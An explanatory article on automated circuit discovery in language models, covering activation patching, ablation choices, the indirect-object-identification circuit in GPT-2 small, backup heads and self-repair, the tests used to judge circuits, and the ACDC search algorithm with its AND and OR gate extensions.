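# Automated Circuit Discovery and the Tests That Judge Circuits

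## Circuits, patching and ablation: the basic ideas

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for locating the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Most of the work concerns language models, which take text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Researchers pick a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for it. They first found circuits by hand, but since 2023 algorithms have done much of the searching, and a second body of work has developed on how to tell a good circuit from a bad one.

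Both the search and the tests depend on overwriting some of the values inside the network while it runs and measuring how the output changes.

### The network as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of the input into a vector, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with two kinds of component. The 12 attention heads in each layer move information between positions in the text. A head working at the last word computes a weight for each position up to that point and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every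 token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, rather than replacing the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. In a model with 12 heads per layer, the input to a head in layer 9 (numbering starts at zero) is therefore a sum of 118 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 108 earlier heads, and the outputs of 9 earlier MLP layers.

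Because the input is a plain sum, a researcher can take out one term and put another in its place, for one recipient, and leave the rest alone. This is what justifies drawing the model as a computational graph in which the heads and MLP layers are nodes and every earlier node has an edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them. (The heads of a single layer run in parallel, so they have no edges to each other.)

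Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The total is this high because they count three separate inputs for each attention head. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Of these edges, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. With a single input per head, the total would be 11,611. The structure of the graph is therefore partly a choice, and researchers have also used coarser graphs, with whole layers as nodes, and finer ones, with individual neurons as nodes or a separate node for each token position.

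A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. Everything outside it is the complement.

### A task and its corrupted prompts

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Outputting the name that appears only once solves the task. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to".

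Most experiments also need a corrupted input, a near-identical prompt that does not lead to the same answer. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so that no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary", which gives a valid IOI prompt whose answer is "John".

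These choices matter because an experiment built on a pair of prompts can only detect components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts will find components that deal with which politician is named, but it will miss any that register that the answer should be a country, since that is true of both prompts. Writing good pairs is also a practical bottleneck. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe *CircuitKIT*, a software library with thirteen discovery algorithms, eleven of which require a clean and a corrupted prompt for every example.

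### Overwriting an activation

An activation is the value a component produces on a given input. Ablating a component means overwriting its activation to remove the information it carries, which requires choosing a replacement value.

Zero ablation, the easiest option, replaces a component's output with zeros. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. It can also put the network into a state that never occurs on real text. Hanna and colleagues note that the model may then break even though the ablated component had nothing to do with the task.

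Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on a corrupted input. Both keep the network closer to its normal range than zero ablation does, and both delete less information. Suppose a head's output encodes both that the next word is a name and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes both facts. Averaging over sentences with random names removes "Mary" but keeps "a name comes next", because that part is constant across the reference set. Resampling from the Alice and Bob prompt also keeps "a name comes next" but replaces Mary with another name.

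The reference set therefore has to be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, even though the task uses two names. A name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the signal that the circuit has to compute. Later work measured how much a circuit's score depends on such choices.

Experimenters also choose where to intervene. Node patching overwrites a component's output, so every later component receives the altered value. Edge patching alters the value for only one recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference using two cases with three components. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result. Node patching cannot distinguish these cases, because overwriting either A or B changes C in both. Patching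 only the edge from A to C reveals which case holds, because it changes C only in the second. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to chosen routes through several components.

### Measuring the change

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 14.0 and "John" 10.5, the difference is 3.5. A name's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so Mary is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as John. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task.

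A component that adds 2 to the logits of both names leaves the logit difference at 3.5, so the measure excludes the effect of components that only promote names in general. The logit difference also behaves roughly linearly, whereas probabilities do not. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The measure's weakness is that it can rise because the logit for "John" falls, even if the logit for "Mary" stays the same. If a corrupted run strongly favours "John", a patch that only damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial recovery of "Mary".

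KL divergence compares the whole output instead. For the full model's distribution P and the altered model's distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the full model gives Mary 50%, John 2% and all other words together 48%, and that after some ablation the figures are 25%, 1% and 74%. Treating the other words as a single outcome, the divergence is

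0.50 · ln 2 + 0.02 · ln 2 + 0.48 · ln(0.48/0.74) ≈ 0.15.

Mary is 25 times as probable as John both before and after, so the logit difference is unchanged. KL divergence does reflect the change, because the model now assigns less probability to a name than it did before.

Whether KL divergence or logit difference is the better measure depends on the question. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) considered KL divergence the least flawed of the measures they tried. One reason was that a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model, for instance when it leaves out heads that push against the right answer, and it is then unclear whether a further increase is good or bad. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when measures disagree. They grant that KL divergence penalises deviations in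 either direction, but it also tracks variation in the output that is unrelated to the task.

### One patching experiment, in two directions

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input, and measures the effect on the output. We can illustrate this with head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) and the prompt about Mary and John, using invented logit differences.

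1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and store the output of head 9.9 at the last word.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", say 3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but put the stored output in place of the head's own. The logit difference is now, say, 2.3.

The drop of 1.2 is the effect of the patch. Wang and colleagues did this for every head in the model, averaging over many prompts and patching only the head's direct route to the output, which passes through no other head. Few heads made much difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three turned out to attend mainly to the indirect object and copy the name they attend to. Patching them lowered the logit difference because the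 corrupted prompt has no Mary to copy.

Noising patches corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising patches clean values into a corrupted run. For example, the logit difference might be 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompt, whose answer is "John". If restoring one head's clean output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference to −1.4, that head has recovered 2.1 points of the 7.0-point gap, or 30%.

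Noising shows which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it, so one is not simply the reverse of the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on A and B.

| | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | breaks the behaviour | no effect, B still works |
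| Denoising A alone | no effect, B is still corrupted | restores the behaviour |

Noising alone misses A and B in the right-hand column, and denoising alone misses them in the left-hand column. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the left-hand arrangement. Wang and colleagues found an example of the right-hand one when they ablated the main name-copying heads and other heads, which they named backup heads, took over most of their function.

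When a researcher uses denoising to restore a late component to its clean value, that value already reflects clean versions of everything upstream. One patch near the output can therefore restore the behaviour without revealing anything about the earlier parts. A successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the circuit but may miss the rest.

### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a proposed circuit, researchers patch many edges at once. The usual procedure is to run the clean prompt and noise the entire complement, so that the clean signal can travel only along the circuit's edges. In the version of Hanna and colleagues, each node v receives

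input to v = Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ],

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u. The switch i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, z′(u) is the output of u on the corrupted prompt, and z(u) is its output in the current run. With every switch at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 it is the model on the corrupted prompt. Note that z(u) is not the clean value of u. Node u may itself have received partly corrupted input, so an edge missing early in the network also distorts what the circuit's later edges carry.

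One could instead denoise the circuit's components in a corrupted run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that clean information can then leak through edges outside the circuit, which makes denoising a weaker check on the circuit's edges.

If the circuit alone behaves like the full model, it is faithful. Tasks come with different scales, so Hanna and colleagues normalise the result:

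faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

Here m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean inputs and b′ its score on corrupted inputs. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, and the circuit has 2.9. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the gap between the model's clean and corrupted scores. Faithfulness can also be above 1 or below 0. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.8 would get 1.1, and one with 0.2 would get −0.1. A value above 1 is no better than 1, because the aim is to match the model, not outperform it.

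A faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit, because the whole network always scores 1. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. Wang and colleagues added two further criteria, completeness (whether the circuit is missing anything) and minimality (whether it contains anything unnecessary).

### Too many subgraphs to try

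Scoring every candidate circuit and keeping the smallest one that is faithful enough would find the best circuit, but there are too many candidates to score. Each edge is either in or out, so a graph with n edges has 2^n subgraphs. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that number has 9,781 digits. Choosing only among the 144 attention heads still leaves about 2 × 10^43 possibilities, and each one would need its own runs of the model.

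Testing the edges one at a time takes far less computation, with one patched run per edge for each prompt, but it isn't enough because the effects of separate edges don't simply add up. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, noising each one alone suggests that neither matters, yet removing both destroys the behaviour. A workable method can score only a tiny fraction of the subgraphs, and choosing which ones to score requires an assumption about how the effects of edges combine.

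## 2022: a circuit found by hand and three tests for judging it

Wang and colleagues avoided a search over subgraphs by starting at the output and working backwards. They looked for the heads that directly change the logit difference between the two names, then for the heads that influence those, and continued until they reached the words of the prompt. They claim that GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which together carry out a three-step algorithm:

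1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Path patching measures how much one head, the sender, influences chosen receivers through paths that include no other head. Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receivers are the queries of the name-copying heads, which determine where those heads attend. The procedure has three steps.

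1. Run the clean prompt and the three-name corrupted prompt, and store the output of every head on both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with 7.9 set to its corrupted output and every other head fixed at its clean output. Only the MLP layers recompute. Save the queries that the name-copying heads would now compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the saved queries, and let everything after them recompute as usual. The change in logit difference is the effect of this one connection.

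Step 2 holds the other heads fixed because the altered output of head 7.9 could otherwise reach the receivers through a head in layer 8.

When the receiver is the output, the method singles out the five heads already mentioned. Wang and colleagues call three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, name movers. These heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other two heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, have similar attention patterns but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes.

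The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something has to direct them to "Mary" and away from "John". Path patching into their queries identified four heads that do this, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John). They attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on two pieces of information: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means "John" now had the higher logit. Reversing the name information lowered the difference only to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. The second step of the algorithm therefore depends mostly on where the repeated name first occurred, and less on which name it is.

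Going back another step, Wang and colleagues found the heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to "went", using that record |
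| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The evidence is weaker for three of the heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which have blurred attention patterns. Wang and colleagues included them because they affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which stayed switched on throughout. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. So the 26 heads explain how information moves between words, but what the MLP layers contribute is still an open question.

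One prediction of the algorithm can be checked without ablation. If the model relies on repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

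Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they checked whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads were now writing the name. The team kept the eight heads with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, and they describe this choice as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. The other four are a mixed group that includes head 11.2, which favours "John".

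### The three tests

The behaviour survives the loss of its main heads, so a circuit can reproduce it without containing everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference on IOI prompts when every head outside C is set to its mean value from the three-name prompts. C\K is the circuit with the set of nodes K also ablated, and M\K is the full model with K ablated.

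- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C\K) − F(M\K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every node v in C, there should be some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C\(K ∪ {v})) − F(C\K)| is large.

Faithfulness here is a gap, so 0 is the best value, whereas the normalised score in the previous section is best at 1. Completeness extends the comparison by removing the same parts from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should deteriorate in the same way. For minimality, v only has to matter in some context, because a working substitute can hide its effect.

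Wang and colleagues motivate the tests with a model that runs two separate subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and joins their results with an OR. We can put numbers on it using a formula from Conmy and colleagues, who note that an ordinary nonlinearity is enough to produce an OR gate:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let x be 1 if C₁ is working and 0 if it is not, let y be the same for C₂, and let the logit difference be 3.5 times the output. With both subcircuits working, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. With one of them it is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and with neither it is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.

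Now suppose a researcher finds only C₁. The full model and C₁ alone both have a logit difference of 3.5, so the faithfulness gap is 0 even though half the mechanism is missing. The completeness test reveals the omission when K is all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so F(C₁\K) = 0, but the model still has C₂, so F(M\K) = 3.5. The incompleteness score is therefore 3.5, the maximum possible.

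The circuit containing both C₁ and C₂ passes this test, but whether it looks minimal depends on the choice of K. Suppose v is a node in C₁ that C₁ cannot work without. If K is empty, removing v changes nothing because C₂ still gives a logit difference of 3.5, so the minimality score is 0 and v looks superfluous. If K is C₂, removing v as well takes the logit difference from 3.5 to 0, so the score is 3.5. The same argument works for the nodes of C₂.

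A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will drop one of the two branches. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) formalize this by dividing a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and gates whose inputs add up. The smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and additive gates but only one edge of each OR gate. They combined noising with denoising to find AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the OR gates they recovered almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates link interchangeable copies, although Chen and colleagues assigned the functions using Wang and colleagues' head classes.

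### How the IOI circuit scored

The full model has a logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit comes within 0.46 of it, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance. The 87% figure is for mean ablation with a separate average for each template.

Completeness was harder to measure because it covers every subset of the circuit, far too many to try. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small incompleteness scores. The third method, a greedy search, built K one node at a time, each time choosing from a random handful the node that gave the highest score. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

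The circuit therefore fails the completeness test as they defined it, because the score must be small for every K. One of the sets with a large score consists of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which are two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Such mixtures have no obvious interpretation, so the failure indicates that something is missing but not what it is. Wang and colleagues reported the failure and left it for future work.

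On the minimality test, every node scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but the scores varied widely. Removing head 0.1 after the other two duplicate token heads lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after Wang and colleagues had removed many other heads to make the difference visible. The score is an absolute value, so a node also passes if removing it improves the result. Both negative name movers pass for this reason, since removing the pair raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07.

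For comparison, Wang and colleagues scored a naive circuit of 13 heads. It has the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, but no negative or backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the naive circuit is both smaller and more faithful by this measure.

It is nevertheless much easier to show that the naive circuit is incomplete. Choosing K at random or as a whole class of heads is enough, although these choices revealed little wrong with the 26-head circuit. For example, if K is the set of name movers, removing it leaves the naive circuit with no heads to copy the name, while the full model still has backup heads that can.

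The naive circuit's gap is low largely because the effects of its missing heads cancel out. Without its two negative heads, the 26-head circuit reaches 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. Also removing the other eleven heads that the naive circuit lacks brings the figure back down to within 0.1 of the model's. Because omissions with opposite effects can offset each other, a better faithfulness score need not mean that a circuit contains more of the mechanism. Completeness distinguishes the two circuits only to a limited extent, since both had similarly large incompleteness scores under the greedy search.

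### Why backup heads make ablations hard to read

Because of backup heads, a small drop in performance after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated component is unimportant, though it is usually read that way. Ablating a name mover head understates its importance because backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating a backup head in the intact model also has little effect, because the name movers are still working.

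Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again on IOI. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model.

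Their remedy is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. With this method, a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. The method requires someone to specify the primary heads first.

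Gong and colleagues then tested completeness for one choice of K, the three name movers, by comparing how far removing them lowers the logit difference in the circuit and in the model. The mismatch was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit, and 0.24 when they added their own top eight heads to the circuit without backups. Adding heads from a rival ranking reduced it to 0.18, but removing those heads had effects much less like those of removing the documented backups. A low incompleteness score therefore does not guarantee that the added heads are the right ones.

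This kind of compensation, called self-repair, also occurs outside IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that Wang and colleagues had guessed was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it on general text across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually partial but sometimes overshot the original effect, and it varied so much between prompts that no fixed correction to an ablation result would remove the problem.

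Part of the repair on IOI comes from the negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses copying. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI, the name movers predict "Mary" and 10.7 lowers that name's logit. When the name movers are removed, 10.7 has less to suppress, so the logit difference partly recovers without any head taking on a new function. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative heads.

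Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to backup in general. They place the strength of an upstream signal on a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a fixed slope γ. Take a head with own = 0.7 and γ = −0.6 (invented values). It contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.7 once the signal is neutral. An experimenter who compares only those two points would conclude that a dormant head had switched on, although its response to the signal never changed.

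Seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention can reach fit the line, all with negative slopes. This supports the proposal but doesn't settle it, because three heads do not fit and most of the evidence comes from a different task, in which four larger models judge statements true or false. If the proposal is right, the amount of apparent backup depends on where an ablation falls on the scale. Zero, mean and resample ablation fall at different points, and those points vary from prompt to prompt.

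### Counterexamples to the tests

Even without measurement problems, the tests' formal definitions can fail to match the ideas behind them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván built small networks for which the three tests produce odd results.

In one of them, node A performs the task perfectly. A second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the network adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, so the full network scores F = 1, and A alone also scores 1. Zero-ablating only one of the constant nodes leaves the other's output uncancelled, and the score drops to 0.

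| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | no | no | yes |

The three-node circuit passes every test, although two of its nodes together contribute nothing. It counts as minimal because the test removes one node at a time, and removing any single node severely damages the circuit's performance. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should also consider removing groups of nodes.

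The circuit with A and +1 has a different problem. It is incomplete, yet deleting +1 makes it complete, even though the test should detect missing parts. This happens because K can be the empty set, in which case the incompleteness score is just the faithfulness gap. Any unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete by definition, whether it has too few nodes or too many. The test also only removes nodes from the circuit, so it does not identify which additions would help.

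The result even depends on how finely someone draws the graph. Merging the −1 and +1 nodes gives a single node that always outputs 0, and removing it changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting that node in two again makes the circuit minimal, although the computation is the same throughout. The finer graph hides unnecessary parts that the coarser graph exposes, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

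These examples assume zero ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would replace each constant with itself and so avoid the problem in this network. But the problem doesn't depend on constants. If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the score by 2, and removing both leaves it unchanged. The name movers and negative name movers oppose each other in roughly this way.

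Niels and Iván also consider a network in which node B₁ normally inhibits its backup, B₂. A circuit with B₁ but not B₂ is faithful and minimal, but it fails the completeness test because the full network still works without B₁ and the circuit does not. To pass, a circuit must include every backup. They think one can argue for or against that requirement. A backup plays no part in how the intact model produces its answer, but it is needed to predict what the model will do after someone removes a part.

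## 2023: ACDC, the search that tests one connection at a time

Wang and colleagues chose their patching experiments by hand, which is slow and becomes harder with larger models and more complicated behaviours. Conmy and colleagues compared their study with several others and found that circuit researchers had followed much the same workflow:

1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, and pick a metric for how well the model performs.
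2. Decide what counts as a node in the computational graph.
3. Patch nodes and edges again and again, starting at the output, and discard the ones that make no difference.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates step 3. People still have to do the first two steps and work out what the surviving components do. For example, Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the resulting graph, information about the name passes through an MLP layer at the word "is". In ordinary runs of the model, they then found attention patterns that fitted this route, with middle-layer heads attending to the name and late heads attending to "is".

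### The algorithm

ACDC starts with the whole graph G and deletes edges one at a time. Let H be the graph that remains at any point. ACDC scores H by running the clean prompt with every deleted edge noised. D(H) is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of H, averaged over all the prompts. The search then goes as follows:

1. Set H to the whole graph, so that D(H) = 0.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
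3. Take the next node v in this order, and go through the edges that enter it.
4. For each edge w→v, delete it temporarily and compute D for the smaller graph.
5. If D has risen by less than a threshold τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back.
6. After the last node, return H as the circuit.

Because the search works backwards, it has already kept or deleted each of v's outgoing edges by the time it reaches v. If it has deleted all of them, nothing that enters v can affect the output, so it deletes every edge into v as well.

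ACDC is a greedy search. It makes each decision once and never revisits it, so the result can depend on the order in which it tests the edges into a node. Conmy and colleagues usually tested later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On one task they got better results by reversing the order within each layer.

### How small increases add up

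The threshold limits how much each deletion can add to the divergence, but it does not limit the total. D starts at 0 and rises by less than τ each time, so after k deletions the only guarantee is that

D(H) < kτ.

With τ = 0.01 and 1,000 deletions, the final divergence could be almost 10 even though every deletion looked harmless.

Two of Conmy and colleagues' runs show how far this happens in practice. Both used a four-layer model on the Docstring task, in which the model completes a Python function's documentation by naming the right argument. The model's graph has 1,377 edges.

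| Threshold τ | Edges deleted | Upper limit kτ | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |

The measured values are far below the limit, as expected if most deletions change almost nothing, but they are still 66 and 13 times the threshold τ. Researchers therefore can't predict from τ how faithful a circuit will be, and have to measure the faithfulness of the finished circuit separately.

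### Running the search by hand

A network with four edges is enough to show how ACDC handles a backup. Heads A and B feed an MLP layer M, which feeds the output, and head C feeds the output directly. Let a, b and c be 1 when the edge from that head carries its clean value and 0 when it carries its corrupted value. M computes the OR function from the previous section,

m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

and the logit difference between the only two possible answers is 3m + 0.5c. The full model therefore has a logit difference of 3.5 and gives the right answer a probability of 97%. With τ = 0.05, the search makes four tests, each with the earlier deletions still in force:

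| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | D without it | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → output | 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.356 | keep |
| C → output | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | delete |
| B → M | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0 | delete |
| A → M | 0 | 0.561 | 0.557 | keep |

The remaining circuit is A → M → output. Its logit difference is 3.0, so it is fairly faithful, but it contains only one of the two branches. If ACDC had tested A → M before B → M, it would have deleted A and kept B.

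Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would keep head C, whose deletion adds 0.004. The search would still remove one of the two branches, because deleting whichever is tested first adds exactly zero, which is below any positive threshold.

Conmy and colleagues confirmed the problem by building a one-layer transformer that contained an OR gate. ACDC recovered only one of the gate's two inputs. They thought this would be easy to fix, but considered it more important to find out which improvements help on real language models.

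### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues recover both branches by running a denoising search as well as ACDC's usual noising search. The denoising search starts from the corrupted run and inserts the clean value of one edge at a time. If the output changes by more than the threshold, the search includes the edge in the circuit and restores its corrupted value. Otherwise, it excludes the edge and leaves the clean value in place.

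In the four-edge network, giving M the clean value of A raises the logit difference by 3. The search records A → M and restores the corrupted value. It then tests the clean value of B, which also raises the logit difference by 3, so it keeps both branches.

Denoising has the opposite weakness, which appears if M computes AND instead, with m = ReLU(a + b − 1). Restoring A's clean value alone leaves m at 0, so the search rejects A → M. With A's clean value still in place, restoring B's raises m to 1, so the search keeps only B → M. If M is what Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate, which adds its inputs, each edge has its own effect under both noising and denoising.

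| Gate | m | Noising search keeps | Denoising search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(a + b − 1) | both edges | one edge |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | one edge | both edges |
| ADDER | a + b | both edges | both edges |

Their modified ACDC tests each edge in both directions and adds the two increases in divergence. It deletes the edge only if the sum is below τ. In the OR network, deleting B → M doesn't increase the divergence in the noising test but increases it a lot in the denoising test, so the edge stays. A → M stays for the same reason. This takes two tests per edge instead of one.

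Chen and colleagues also label each edge by comparing the results of the two searches. An edge that only the noising search keeps is an AND edge, one that only the denoising search keeps is an OR edge, and one that both keep is an ADDER edge. These labels can't be exact when the search is greedy. In the OR network, the noising search keeps A → M and the denoising search keeps both branches, so B → M is labeled OR but A → M is mislabeled as ADDER.

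The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore use circuits with equal numbers of edges. They acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which responds when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Changing either input alone changes the output of an XOR gate, so both searches would keep both edges and the gate would be mislabeled as an ADDER.

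The labels predicted how edges behave in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues deleted one or two edges into the same node and measured the increase in KL divergence on IOI. Deleting one AND edge increased the divergence about as much as deleting two. Deleting a single OR edge increased it little, and for ADDER edges the second deletion increased it substantially further.

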